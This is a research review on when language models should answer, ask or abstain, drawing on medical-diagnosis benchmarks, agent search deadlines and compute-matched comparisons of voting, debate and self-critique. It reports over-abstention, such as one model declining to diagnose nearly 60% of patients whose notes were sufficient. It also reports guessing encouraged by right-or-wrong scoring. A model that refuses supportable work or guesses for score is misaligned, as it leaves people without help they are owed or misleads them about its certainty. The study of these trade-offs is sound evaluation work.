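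One likely reason models answer without sufficient evidence is how developers score them. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests reward guessing when they mark answers only as right or wrong. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

The problem extends beyond medicine. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain in a wide range of situations, including ambiguous and incomplete questions. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark's findings that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining, and that models recognized the need to abstain least often on the medical questions.

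### Prompts that trade one error for another

Presacan and colleagues also built a test, Safe-Psych, from 1,048 patient notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, which the model can receive one at a time. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, from which section onward. They agreed on the first question in 90.4% of cases, and a third psychiatrist settled the rest.

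Nine models first received the complete notes and were allowed to abstain. Most of them still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. The rates for insufficient notes are imprecise because only about 10% of the notes were insufficient.

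When models received patient notes one section at a time and the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, most diagnoses came too early. At the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in about a quarter of the cases that called for it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 10%. Telling the models to ask or abstain when unsure led to fewer premature diagnoses and more timely ones, but it also left many patients without a diagnosis despite sufficient evidence.

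Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, found a similar trade-off when they gave Qwen3.8-27B more ways to avoid a premature answer. They showed the model 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients, making 200 situations. The model could diagnose or abstain in one version, and could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence or defer to a doctor in the other.

The model made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones when it had two options, and 78 correct and 30 wrong when it had three. With the third option, it avoided 14 of its original errors, nearly all by deferring to a doctor, but new errors replaced most of them. It also lost 43 of its original correct diagnoses, and new correct ones replaced only some of these.

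The model also asked for more information in half of the situations where it already had everything. The prompt did not indicate that nothing was left, which makes this less surprising. But Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 6% of those situations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%, so models can behave very differently under the same instruction.

### Timing answers against the evidence

Feng and colleagues' own test, MedEVM, measures timing more precisely. It divides 1,050 published case reports into an average of 25.6 items each, and after every item the model either waits or gives a final diagnosis. The evidence becomes sufficient at item 21.3 on average, so a model has many opportunities to answer too early. A model with a 10% chance of doing so at each of 20 items would answer prematurely in 88% of cases (1 − 0.9²⁰).

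Psychiatrists set the sufficiency points in Safe-Psych, but language models set them in MedEVM. Three models from different companies marked each MedEVM case separately, and the researchers kept only cases where all three chose the same item and a fourth model confirmed it. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases, and the majority judged 94% of them correctly annotated. Keeping only cases where the models agreed favors those with a clear turning point, so sufficiency is probably harder to judge in ordinary practice.

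The researchers tested nine models with thinking off and seven of them with thinking on. Accuracy in the table covers only cases where the model gave a diagnosis.

| Model | Premature answers, thinking off | Premature answers, thinking on | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
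| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

With thinking on, all seven models answered prematurely in at least 94% of cases, and six of them became much less accurate. Small errors in marking the point where the evidence became sufficient cannot explain the premature answers, because the rate was still 85.5% to 98.4% when the researchers counted answers up to two items early as timely.

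Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning can reinforce premature answers. Another possible explanation is that, with thinking off, the models seem better at waiting for evidence than they are, because their input contains a growing list of their own "wait" replies and they may just continue the pattern. In a later test on 200 cases, showing DeepSeek-V4-Flash only its last two actions reduced the share of cases it never answered from 39.5% to 1.0%. With thinking on, a model may consider each new item more independently and so have more chances to commit to an answer. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

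The models usually had the knowledge needed to make the diagnosis. When thinking was off and a run reached the sufficiency point, they assigned an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86 to the correct diagnosis once the decisive item had arrived.

The models' answers also depended on the order of the evidence. Shuffling the items before the sufficiency point changed 29.0% to 52.9% of outcomes. Assigning different letters to the options changed 9.7% to 28.8%, so part of the reordering effect may reflect a general sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

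To measure the harm from early answers, the researchers blocked every diagnosis before the sufficiency point. The model was not told about the block and could answer freely once it was lifted. Among cases the model had originally answered too early, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, with Qwen3-8B rising from 10.4% to 55.6%. Only 1.9% to 6.2% of these cases changed from right to wrong.

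This is strong evidence that missing information caused many of the errors. But the gate is an oracle, because it uses the point at which the evidence becomes sufficient, which a real system would not know. Its overall benefit also depends on how often a model answers too early. Kimi-K2.5 answered prematurely in only 166 of 1,050 cases, so its gain of 33.7 points on those cases amounted to 5.3 points overall.

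### Separating the check from added knowledge

Feng and colleagues then built a system that has to judge sufficiency for itself. For each new item, it works as follows:

1. The system searches a knowledge base, built from other case reports, for findings that distinguish the possible diagnoses.
2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. If it proposes one, the same model reviews the proposal in a separate context. It explains which findings favor the diagnosis over its rivals, names any missing information that could change the choice, and quotes the patient's record.
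4. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record word for word.
5. The system submits the diagnosis if the reviewer accepts it and the quotations are valid. Otherwise, it waits for the next item.

The full system raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models, with unanswered cases counted as errors. But it also changed the response format and showed the model only its last two actions, so the researchers separated the effects on 200 cases.

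| Model | Original setup | New format and shorter history | New format plus reviewer | New format plus knowledge base | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5% | 57.5% | 63.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.0% | 46.5% | 50.5% | 58.5% | 63.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |

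Claude Opus 4.8 improved by 51.1 points, mainly because it less often waited too long to answer. In the original setup, it never answered 56.0% of the cases. The new format and shorter history, neither of which involves checking evidence, reduced this to 12.5%. On the full set of cases, the system hardly changed the rate of premature answers, which went from 11.3% to 10.9%.

For the other four models, the knowledge base contributed more than the reviewer. The reviewer alone added 4.0 to 11.0 points to the new format, but Qwen3-32B still did worse than in the original setup. The knowledge base alone added 12.0 to 22.0 points, and combining it with the reviewer added another 3.5 to 4.5.

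The knowledge base also prevented more premature answers than the reviewer did. These four models answered too early in 39.5% to 63.0% of cases with only the reviewer, and in 19.5% to 27.0% with only the knowledge base. A model can more easily detect that a finding is missing if it has information on which finding would separate the remaining diagnoses.

Caution alone did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers gave the system random pages from the knowledge base instead of no pages, Qwen3.8-27B's rate of premature wrong answers fell from 26.0% to 12.5%, but its accuracy rose by only one point. Most of the premature errors it avoided must have turned into later errors or unanswered cases.

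The reviewer can also hurt performance when all the information is available from the start. On a separate set of diagnostic questions of this kind, the system scored 2.2 to 7.8 points higher without the reviewer.

### Asking for the right evidence

MedEVM gives the model the next item of evidence whatever the model does, but a doctor or an assistant usually has to ask for it. Waiting longer to answer therefore helps them only if they ask good questions.

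In *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), models interviewed simulated patients who each had one to four conditions. None of the six models identified the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of cases. In a controlled test with two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 found the one causing the patient's opening complaints about twice as often as the other. Its questions tended to stay close to its first hypothesis.

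The researchers then made GPT-5.6 ask 20 questions instead of letting it choose when to stop. For patients with four conditions, it found only 1.9 on average, and the extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses, so stopping too soon was not the main problem. GPT-5.6 also missed conditions when given the full record, while a simple statistical classifier could recover most two-condition sets from the same record. The model therefore had trouble interpreting the evidence as well as collecting it.

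Yang and Wu tested the value of a model's questions more directly. In 105 situations where Qwen3.8-27B asked for more information, they compared giving it the item it chose with giving it a random item from the same patient's record. The model made a diagnosis in 67.6% of situations after the chosen item and 57.1% after the random one. It made a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of all situations after the chosen item and 38.1% after the random one. But among the diagnoses it made, 64.8% were correct after the chosen item and 66.7% after the random one. The chosen information may have made the model more likely to answer without making its answers more reliable, though the sample is too small to be sure of any of these differences.

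Models may also request too little information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complicated blood cancer cases, each in three rounds. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where they often lacked the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information tended to be more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69. Stronger models may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better, so this correlation does not show that asking more would improve a given model.

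In 65.6% of cases where a model's first-round diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its third-round diagnosis was still not fully right. Anchoring on the first diagnosis is one explanation, but the later rounds also required a more specific diagnosis, and about half of the diagnoses that were right at first no longer met the standard at the end.

### Early assumptions and endless searching

Ordinary conversations can cause the same problem as a medical case revealed in stages. A user may ask for a program in one message and mention an important requirement three messages later. The multi-turn study described earlier found that models scored much lower when they attempted an answer near the start of such a conversation. As Braitsch and colleagues summarize it, the study attributes this to early assumptions from which the models fail to recover. Models could avoid the assumption by asking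 about the missing requirement, but they rarely do. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models sought clarification a third as often as people did.

A system that answers from retrieved documents has to check whether the passages together contain enough to answer the question. An agent that searches for the documents itself can stop too early or keep searching after it has enough.

*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) studied this opposite fault with questions that require facts from several documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20 turns to search, read and answer. It kept a record of confirmed facts with their sources, possible answers ranked by support, and open questions. On questions that needed four linked facts, it ran out of turns 24.7% of the time. In 92% of those failed runs, the correct answer had already appeared in its input.

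The 92% figure probably overstates how often the agent had solved the question, since the right name can appear in a passage before anything connects it to the question. Liu also tested instructing the agent to answer from its record after a certain number of turns if it had at least two confirmed facts.

| Instruction to answer | Questions answered correctly | Ran out of turns | Accuracy when it answered |
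|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 turns | 48.1% | 1.7% | 49.0% |
| After 10 turns | 52.8% | 4.2% | 55.2% |
| After 14 turns | 53.1% | 11.1% | 58.9% |
| After 16 turns | 51.4% | 14.8% | 59.7% |
| Never | 49.1% | 24.7% | 64.6% |

An early deadline produced more answers but made them less accurate. A deadline at 14 turns worked best, raising the total score by 4.0 points, or about 16 questions out of 405. The share of runs with an answer rose by 13.6 points, so most of the additional answers were probably wrong. If a wrong answer is worse than none, it might be better to have no deadline.

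The same deadline raised the score of an agent that kept no structured record only from 42.0% to 42.2%. The record therefore seems to matter when the agent has to answer from what it has found. But the agent never removes a confirmed fact from the record, so a misleading one stays there until the end.

### How to build a check

The experiments suggest a check that compares the possible answers and looks for evidence that separates them:

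1. List the answers that are still plausible, including the possibility that none of the suggested ones is right.
2. For each rival to the leading answer, quote the evidence that rules it out. A lack of evidence for a rival does not rule it out.
3. For each rival that is still open, name the information that would settle the matter and where it could come from.
4. Answer if no remaining rival would change the response. If one would, ask for the missing information, or abstain if nobody can provide it.

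Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, except for sale items. A customer bought a jacket 12 days ago and asks whether they can return it. The purchase is recent enough, but the answer is still no if the jacket was on sale. The assistant should ask whether it was, or look up the order. If it can't find out either way, it should refer the customer to a person. If the customer had bought the jacket 45 days ago, the answer would be no regardless, and asking about the sale would waste a turn.

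The check works better if the developer supplies the distinctions that matter, as Feng and colleagues' knowledge base did. For the shop, that means giving the assistant the return policy and its exceptions. A program can confirm that each quotation is real, but not that it rules out the rival.

A check also needs a rule for stopping. Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, require both low uncertainty and a sufficiently broad search before their system can give a diagnosis. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities p that the model reports for the possible diagnoses, and breadth by the share of the patient's record that it has consulted:

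H = −Σ p log₂ p

V = sections consulted / sections available

If a model gives one diagnosis 90% and another 10%, the entropy H is about 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The second condition is useful because a model can be confident before it has read much. If it reports 90% after reading two of eight sections, H is low, but V, the share of sections read, is only 0.25, so the system can make it continue. However, V doesn't measure relevance, so a model could satisfy the rule by reading the wrong sections. The system relaxes both requirements as the search goes on and limits the number of steps.

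Waiting until no questions remain is a poor stopping rule for tasks with several linked steps. Liu found that this rule lowered scores by about four points, because answering one question usually raised another and the instruction to answer almost never took effect.

How sure the model should be depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the answer is right with probability p, answering is better than abstaining when

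p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model should answer rather than abstain only when its probability of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. These thresholds are useful only if the model's probability estimates are reliable. They also leave out the option of asking the user a question, which may be better than answering or abstaining when the question takes little effort and the reply could change the model's answer.

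A developer should test the check on cases where people have marked the point at which the evidence becomes sufficient, and should report premature, delayed and missing answers separately, along with accuracy. Some cases should provide all the evidence at the start, because a check that prevents early answers may also block good ones when no more evidence is coming.

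## Comparing the remedies at equal cost and choosing among them

Nearly all the remedies make a model write more, and writing more can raise accuracy by itself. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 150 competition problems from MATH-500. A single sample was right 55.7% of the time, and a vote among 16 samples was right 69.3% of the time. A critique method that used 16 times the tokens of a single sample and gained ten points would reach 65.7%, which is better than the single sample but worse than the vote. By the same logic, a method that uses twenty times as many tokens as one answer should be compared with a vote among twenty samples.

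Counting model calls is not enough, because some methods make the model reread a lot of text. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gives the number of samples that use as many tokens as a debate in which K models read each other's latest answers over T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the question and answer. If the question has 200 tokens and each answer has 600, r is 0.75. Five models that debate for three rounds make 15 calls, but they use as many tokens as 45 samples, because each model also reads the other four models' answers in the second and third rounds. The formula counts tokens read and tokens written equally. Tokens read usually cost less, so a developer comparing monetary cost should weight each kind by its price.

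### The 2024 comparison

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) made this point with a broad comparison in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. They allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, including input tokens. They tested mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 questions from each of five datasets covering math, everyday knowledge and facts from several documents.

Self-consistency beat debate and Reflexion on four of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA. The debate ran six copies of a model for three rounds. In the first round the copies answered independently, which is the same as self-consistency with six samples. The later rounds helped less than drawing more samples did, and the copies' answers became more alike with each round.

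Reflexion did worst. It beat self-consistency if it used an answer key to determine when to stop, but not if it used GPT-4's judgment. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recognized 99.2% of right answers but only 15.6% of wrong ones.

The researchers tested tree of thoughts only on the Game of 24. With GPT-4, it did far better than every other method, even after accounting for cost, but with GPT-3.5 it did far worse than a simple vote. Using GPT-4 both to propose and to evaluate steps cost about $160 for 100 games and solved 76% of them. Using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut the cost to $34 and still solved 72%. However, voting is a weak baseline for this game. The original study showed that checking many samples with a program works far better.

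### Later tests on ordinary models

The 2024 study used 100 questions per set and gave no margins of error, so chance could explain some of the differences it found. Mirzaei repeated the comparison on three sizes of Qwen2.5, none of them reasoning models, with 150 questions from each of two math sets. No method had access to the correct answers. The table compares each method's results on MATH-500 with those of a vote that used the same number of generated tokens.

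| Method | Tokens written, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Vote at equal cost, 3B | Accuracy, 7B | Vote at equal cost, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 550 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Self-Refine | 2,705 | 58.7% | 63.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | 3,289 | 60.7% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 73.5% |
| Model picks the best of eight | 4,391 | 52.0% | 66.1% | 71.3% | 73.7% |
| Debate | 4,814 | 64.0% | 66.4% | not tested | not tested |

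Debate beat a single chain but did not beat voting. Across 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than voting, and ten were significantly worse. The token count also favors the more elaborate methods, because it leaves out the tokens they use to read drafts and critiques.

Having the model pick the best of eight samples allows an even cleaner test, because its pick can be compared with the most common answer among the same eight samples. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.3% with the most common answer and 52.0% with its own pick. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7% and 71.3%, so larger models may come to judge as well as a count does, though rewriting showed no such recovery.

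Debate suffers most when the models have little room. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) assume that each model has one limited window for both reading and writing. With a window of W tokens, a question of q tokens, n models and messages of m tokens, the room left for reasoning is

g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c

where c is a small overhead. If W is 4,000, q is 200 and seven other models each send 400 tokens, fewer than 1,000 tokens remain. A model that takes part only in a vote would have almost 3,800.

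In a study of five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. With a window of 1,200 tokens, self-consistency led by an average of 42 percentage points, or 13.7 points when cases in which debate had used nearly the whole window were excluded. With 6,000 tokens, the lead was below one point. Much of debate's disadvantage in this study therefore came from a lack of room to reason, which larger windows provide.

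Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalyzed nine published studies of systems in which several models communicate. On average, these systems scored 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a matching budget. Of 123 results that beat a single answer, 53 did not beat repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the average does not describe the whole field. Debate can also lead models with different answers to agree on a wrong one. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, five debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

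### Whether the ranking holds for reasoning models

Majority voting mostly beats the other methods, at least on the reasoning models of 2025. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on math and science questions. Almost every other method did worse than a vote, including repeated revision, choosing the best sample and merging answers from several models. They ran the revision methods only once, so those results are noisy. Even with 256 samples, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B could not match the reasoning version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Switching to a reasoning model may therefore help more than any of the remedies.

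*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared methods at equal numbers of thinking tokens on questions that required the model to connect several facts. The table shows average accuracy over two sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One chain | Debate | Several chains and a judge |
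|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A single chain did best with budgets of 500 tokens or more, but its lead almost disappeared at the larger budgets. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder set, where debate scored 47.0% with 5,000 tokens and a single chain scored 41.9%. Both methods had the same limit, but Gemini's visible reasoning in a single chain stopped well short of it. When the researchers asked for a more thorough analysis first, the single chain reached 45.5%. Splitting the work into steps also helped when the researchers had replaced 70% of the input with random text.

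The comparison did not test a plain vote, because a judge chose among the separate chains. It supports the low ranking of debate but leaves open how a vote would compare with one long chain. The small comparison on AIME 2024 described earlier, in which tree search did no better than voting, points the same way. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews shows an off-the-shelf model getting better answers from repeated revision than from independent samples, and that revisions tend to return to the same answers. None of these comparisons used the strongest models of late 2026, and specially trained critics may do better.

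### One long chain or several short ones

The single chain in the table improved by 12.8 points between 100 and 1,000 tokens and by less than one point after that. This suggests first giving one chain enough tokens to finish, then using extra tokens for separate samples once a longer limit no longer improves its accuracy. ParaThinker's results fit this pattern, since eight paths were less accurate than one chain at small token budgets and more accurate at large ones.

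The short attempts don't have to include thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) skipped the thinking stage, sampled several answers in parallel and chose among them by confidence. At low token budgets, this beat thinking on most of the benchmarks. With a perfect checker choosing the answer, it matched the accuracy of a full thinking chain in a seventh of the time, because the samples ran in parallel.

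Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 100 responses to each problem by length and found that reasoning models' shorter responses were more often right on the hardest MATH problems. This does not mean that cutting a response short would improve it, since a model that is stuck keeps writing, and the extra length may be a result of its difficulty.

### Overthinking

Overthinking means continuing to reason after it has stopped being useful. Usually it only wastes tokens, but it can also overturn a right answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut off correct chains from four reasoning models after each step to test whether the model could already give the right answer. On average, the models could do so with 61% to 93% of the steps remaining. In six of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the first step was enough for at least half of the chains.

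These figures overstate how much a developer could save. The researchers looked only at chains that ended correctly, which a developer can't identify in advance. They also counted the first cut that gave a right answer, even if the model would have given a different answer at the next one. On the hardest problems the share was lower, down to 46% for the smallest model.

One paper attributes excessive checking to training that rewards right answers and ignores length, since an extra check then carries no penalty. It also proves that under such a reward, no finite stopping time is optimal. That result can hold only if further reasoning keeps raising the chance of success, and this condition fails when further reasoning overturns right answers.

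Thinking can also improve accuracy on easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 95.9% on simple questions without thinking and 98.1% with an average of 1,588 thinking tokens. The researchers call this overthinking, but it removed about half of the errors. On hard problems, thinking raised accuracy from 14.0% to 47.7% and used about 13,900 tokens per question.

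Tran and Kiela provide a rough upper limit, for their harder questions, on how often a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. They checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning. Their figures imply that it did so in only about 4% of the single-chain responses that ended wrong, for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B. The main problem on questions like these is therefore that the model never finds the answer. Abandoned answers may make up a larger share of errors in mathematics, where a model is less likely to lack a fact.

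A small model can also get stuck checking its work repeatedly. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that wrong responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as right ones. Inserting one "wait" into a response that had none made the word about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Suppressing such words shortened responses on MATH-500 by around 1,000 tokens each and hardly changed accuracy. Failures from excessive checking or reaching the length limit became much rarer, so other errors must have become more common.

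### Fixed output limits

A limit on output can make thinking harmful even when the reasoning is sound. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models whose reasoning and final answer share one limit. If the reasoning reaches that limit, there is no room for an answer. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Output limit | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking chains that finished |
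|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 87.5% | 18.0% | 1.4% |
| 512 tokens | 93.1% | 56.9% | 37.4% |

If F is the share of chains that finish, and a and b are the accuracies of finished and unfinished chains, then

accuracy = F × a + (1 − F) × b

With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the chains finished, and 99.0% of those were right. A program that looked for an answer in the unfinished chains found the right one 31.8% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%. At those accuracies, about 91% of the chains would have to finish for thinking to match the 93.1% reached without it. In practice, thinking matched it at around 2,048 tokens. The finished chains were probably answering easier questions, so a longer limit might not bring the rest up to 99%.

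Harder problems need much larger token budgets. On MATH-500, accuracy at 2,048 tokens was still lower with thinking on (54.8%) than with it off (68.4%). Larger models can lose more accuracy under a token limit because they write longer reasoning chains. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 87.5% on GSM8K with thinking on, even at 4,096 tokens, compared with 98.0% with it off.

One remedy is to reserve separate tokens for the answer. Nie and colleagues first had the model answer each question without thinking, then let it reason about the unresolved ones and passed any unfinished reasoning to a separate answering step. With 4,096 tokens for reasoning, this method scored 74.0% on MATH-500, compared with 71.0% for ordinary thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who controls the token limit has a simpler option, which is to raise it until nearly all chains finish.

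### A procedure for choosing

The evidence suggests asking four questions in order, after making sure that the output limit leaves room for a complete answer:

1. **Is information missing?** If so, look it up, ask for it or decline to answer.
2. **Can something outside the model check a finished answer?** If so, generate an answer, run the check and use the result to revise or start again. Explicit conditions that the model can verify one by one are a weaker substitute.
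3. **Can an evaluator score partial solutions reliably?** If so, a tree search may be worth its cost. A program that detects dead ends is the best case, and a model's opinion of an early step is usually too unreliable.
4. **Do independent samples disagree?** Draw three to five. If they disagree, draw more and take a vote. If they agree, further samples will rarely change the result.

Agreement among samples is a reason to stop sampling but doesn't prove the answer is right, so a high-stakes decision may still call for a check by another model. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes drawing too many samples from overthinking, which concerns the length of a single chain.

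**A competition problem with a numeric answer** contains everything needed to solve it. If a short program can test the result, for instance by trying every case, the model should write and run one. Otherwise there is no outside check and no reliable score for half-finished reasoning, so the choice depends on the fourth question. On the hard problems in *OptimalThinkingBench*, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 5,000 tokens per question and Qwen3-8B about 14,000. Five samples would take about 25,000 tokens with gpt-oss-120b or 70,000 with Qwen3-8B. If all five agree, the system returns their answer. If they differ, ten more samples bring the total to about 75,000 or 210,000. The token limit for each chain should be well above the average, or the longest attempts will be cut off and left out of the vote.

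When a model has to fix a bug in code with a test suite, and the bug report doesn't include steps to reproduce the bug, the first step is to find them. The tests then provide an outside check. Suppose the model reads 10,000 tokens of code and test results and writes 4,000 tokens in each attempt. Five attempts then use 50,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, and the system can stop as soon as the tests pass. If two revisions fail in the same way, starting over without the failed patch in the input is sensible, since the model may be stuck on a wrong idea of the cause. A few tests should stay hidden from the model for a final check.

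**A diagnosis from an incomplete record.** Suppose a patient's record fits two conditions, and a blood test missing from it would distinguish them. The procedure stops at the first question. The model lists the conditions, names the test and asks for the result. If the record has 3,000 tokens and the model writes 1,000 for each check, it reads about 6,000 tokens and writes 2,000 over two rounds. Sampling twenty diagnoses would produce 20,000 tokens without supplying the blood test result. If nobody can provide the result, the model should leave the decision to a doctor. Once the result arrives, disagreement among a few samples can show that the case still needs a closer look.

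### Judging the result

A developer should test the chosen method against a baseline with the same token budget, counting critiques, scores, abandoned branches and text that the model rereads. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the budgets don't always have to match exactly. Beating a baseline that used at least as many tokens shows that the method helps, while a baseline that does as well with no more tokens shows that it doesn't. The method and the baseline also need the same tools. If the models in a debate can run tests, the model producing independent samples should be able to run them too.

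Trying many versions and reporting only the best can make a method appear to help when it doesn't. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of 20 arrangements with no real advantage, failing to account for this search produced a false claim of improvement 24.6% of the time. The final comparison should therefore use new questions, and enough of them to detect small differences. With 150 questions, Mirzaei could not reliably detect differences smaller than about five or six points.

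A comparison of remedies should count the answers a remedy changes from right to wrong separately from those it corrects. At 1,000 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a single chain got 124 questions right that a step-by-step team of models missed, and the team got 72 right that the single chain missed. The net difference of 52 questions out of 1,175 doesn't show how often only one of them was right. A developer who knows both counts can look for what the 72 questions have in common and use the team only on questions like them.

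Testers should also split results by how often the model's first answer is right, since a method may help on hard questions and lower accuracy on easy ones. They should estimate that rate from a separate batch of samples. Sorting questions by the same answers the method starts from would distort the result, because accuracy can only rise in a group of wrong answers and only fall in a group of right ones.

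It also helps to record how often the method does more than produce a single chain. On the smallest model in Mirzaei's test, Reflexion judged every first answer correct and never retried, so its score, which looked respectable for the compute used, was that of a single chain.

Correct labels must play no part in deciding when to stop, which attempt to keep or which questions to retry. The tester can use them only after the system has submitted its answer. The system may use an automatic check while it works if users will have the same check in practice, such as a project's existing tests.
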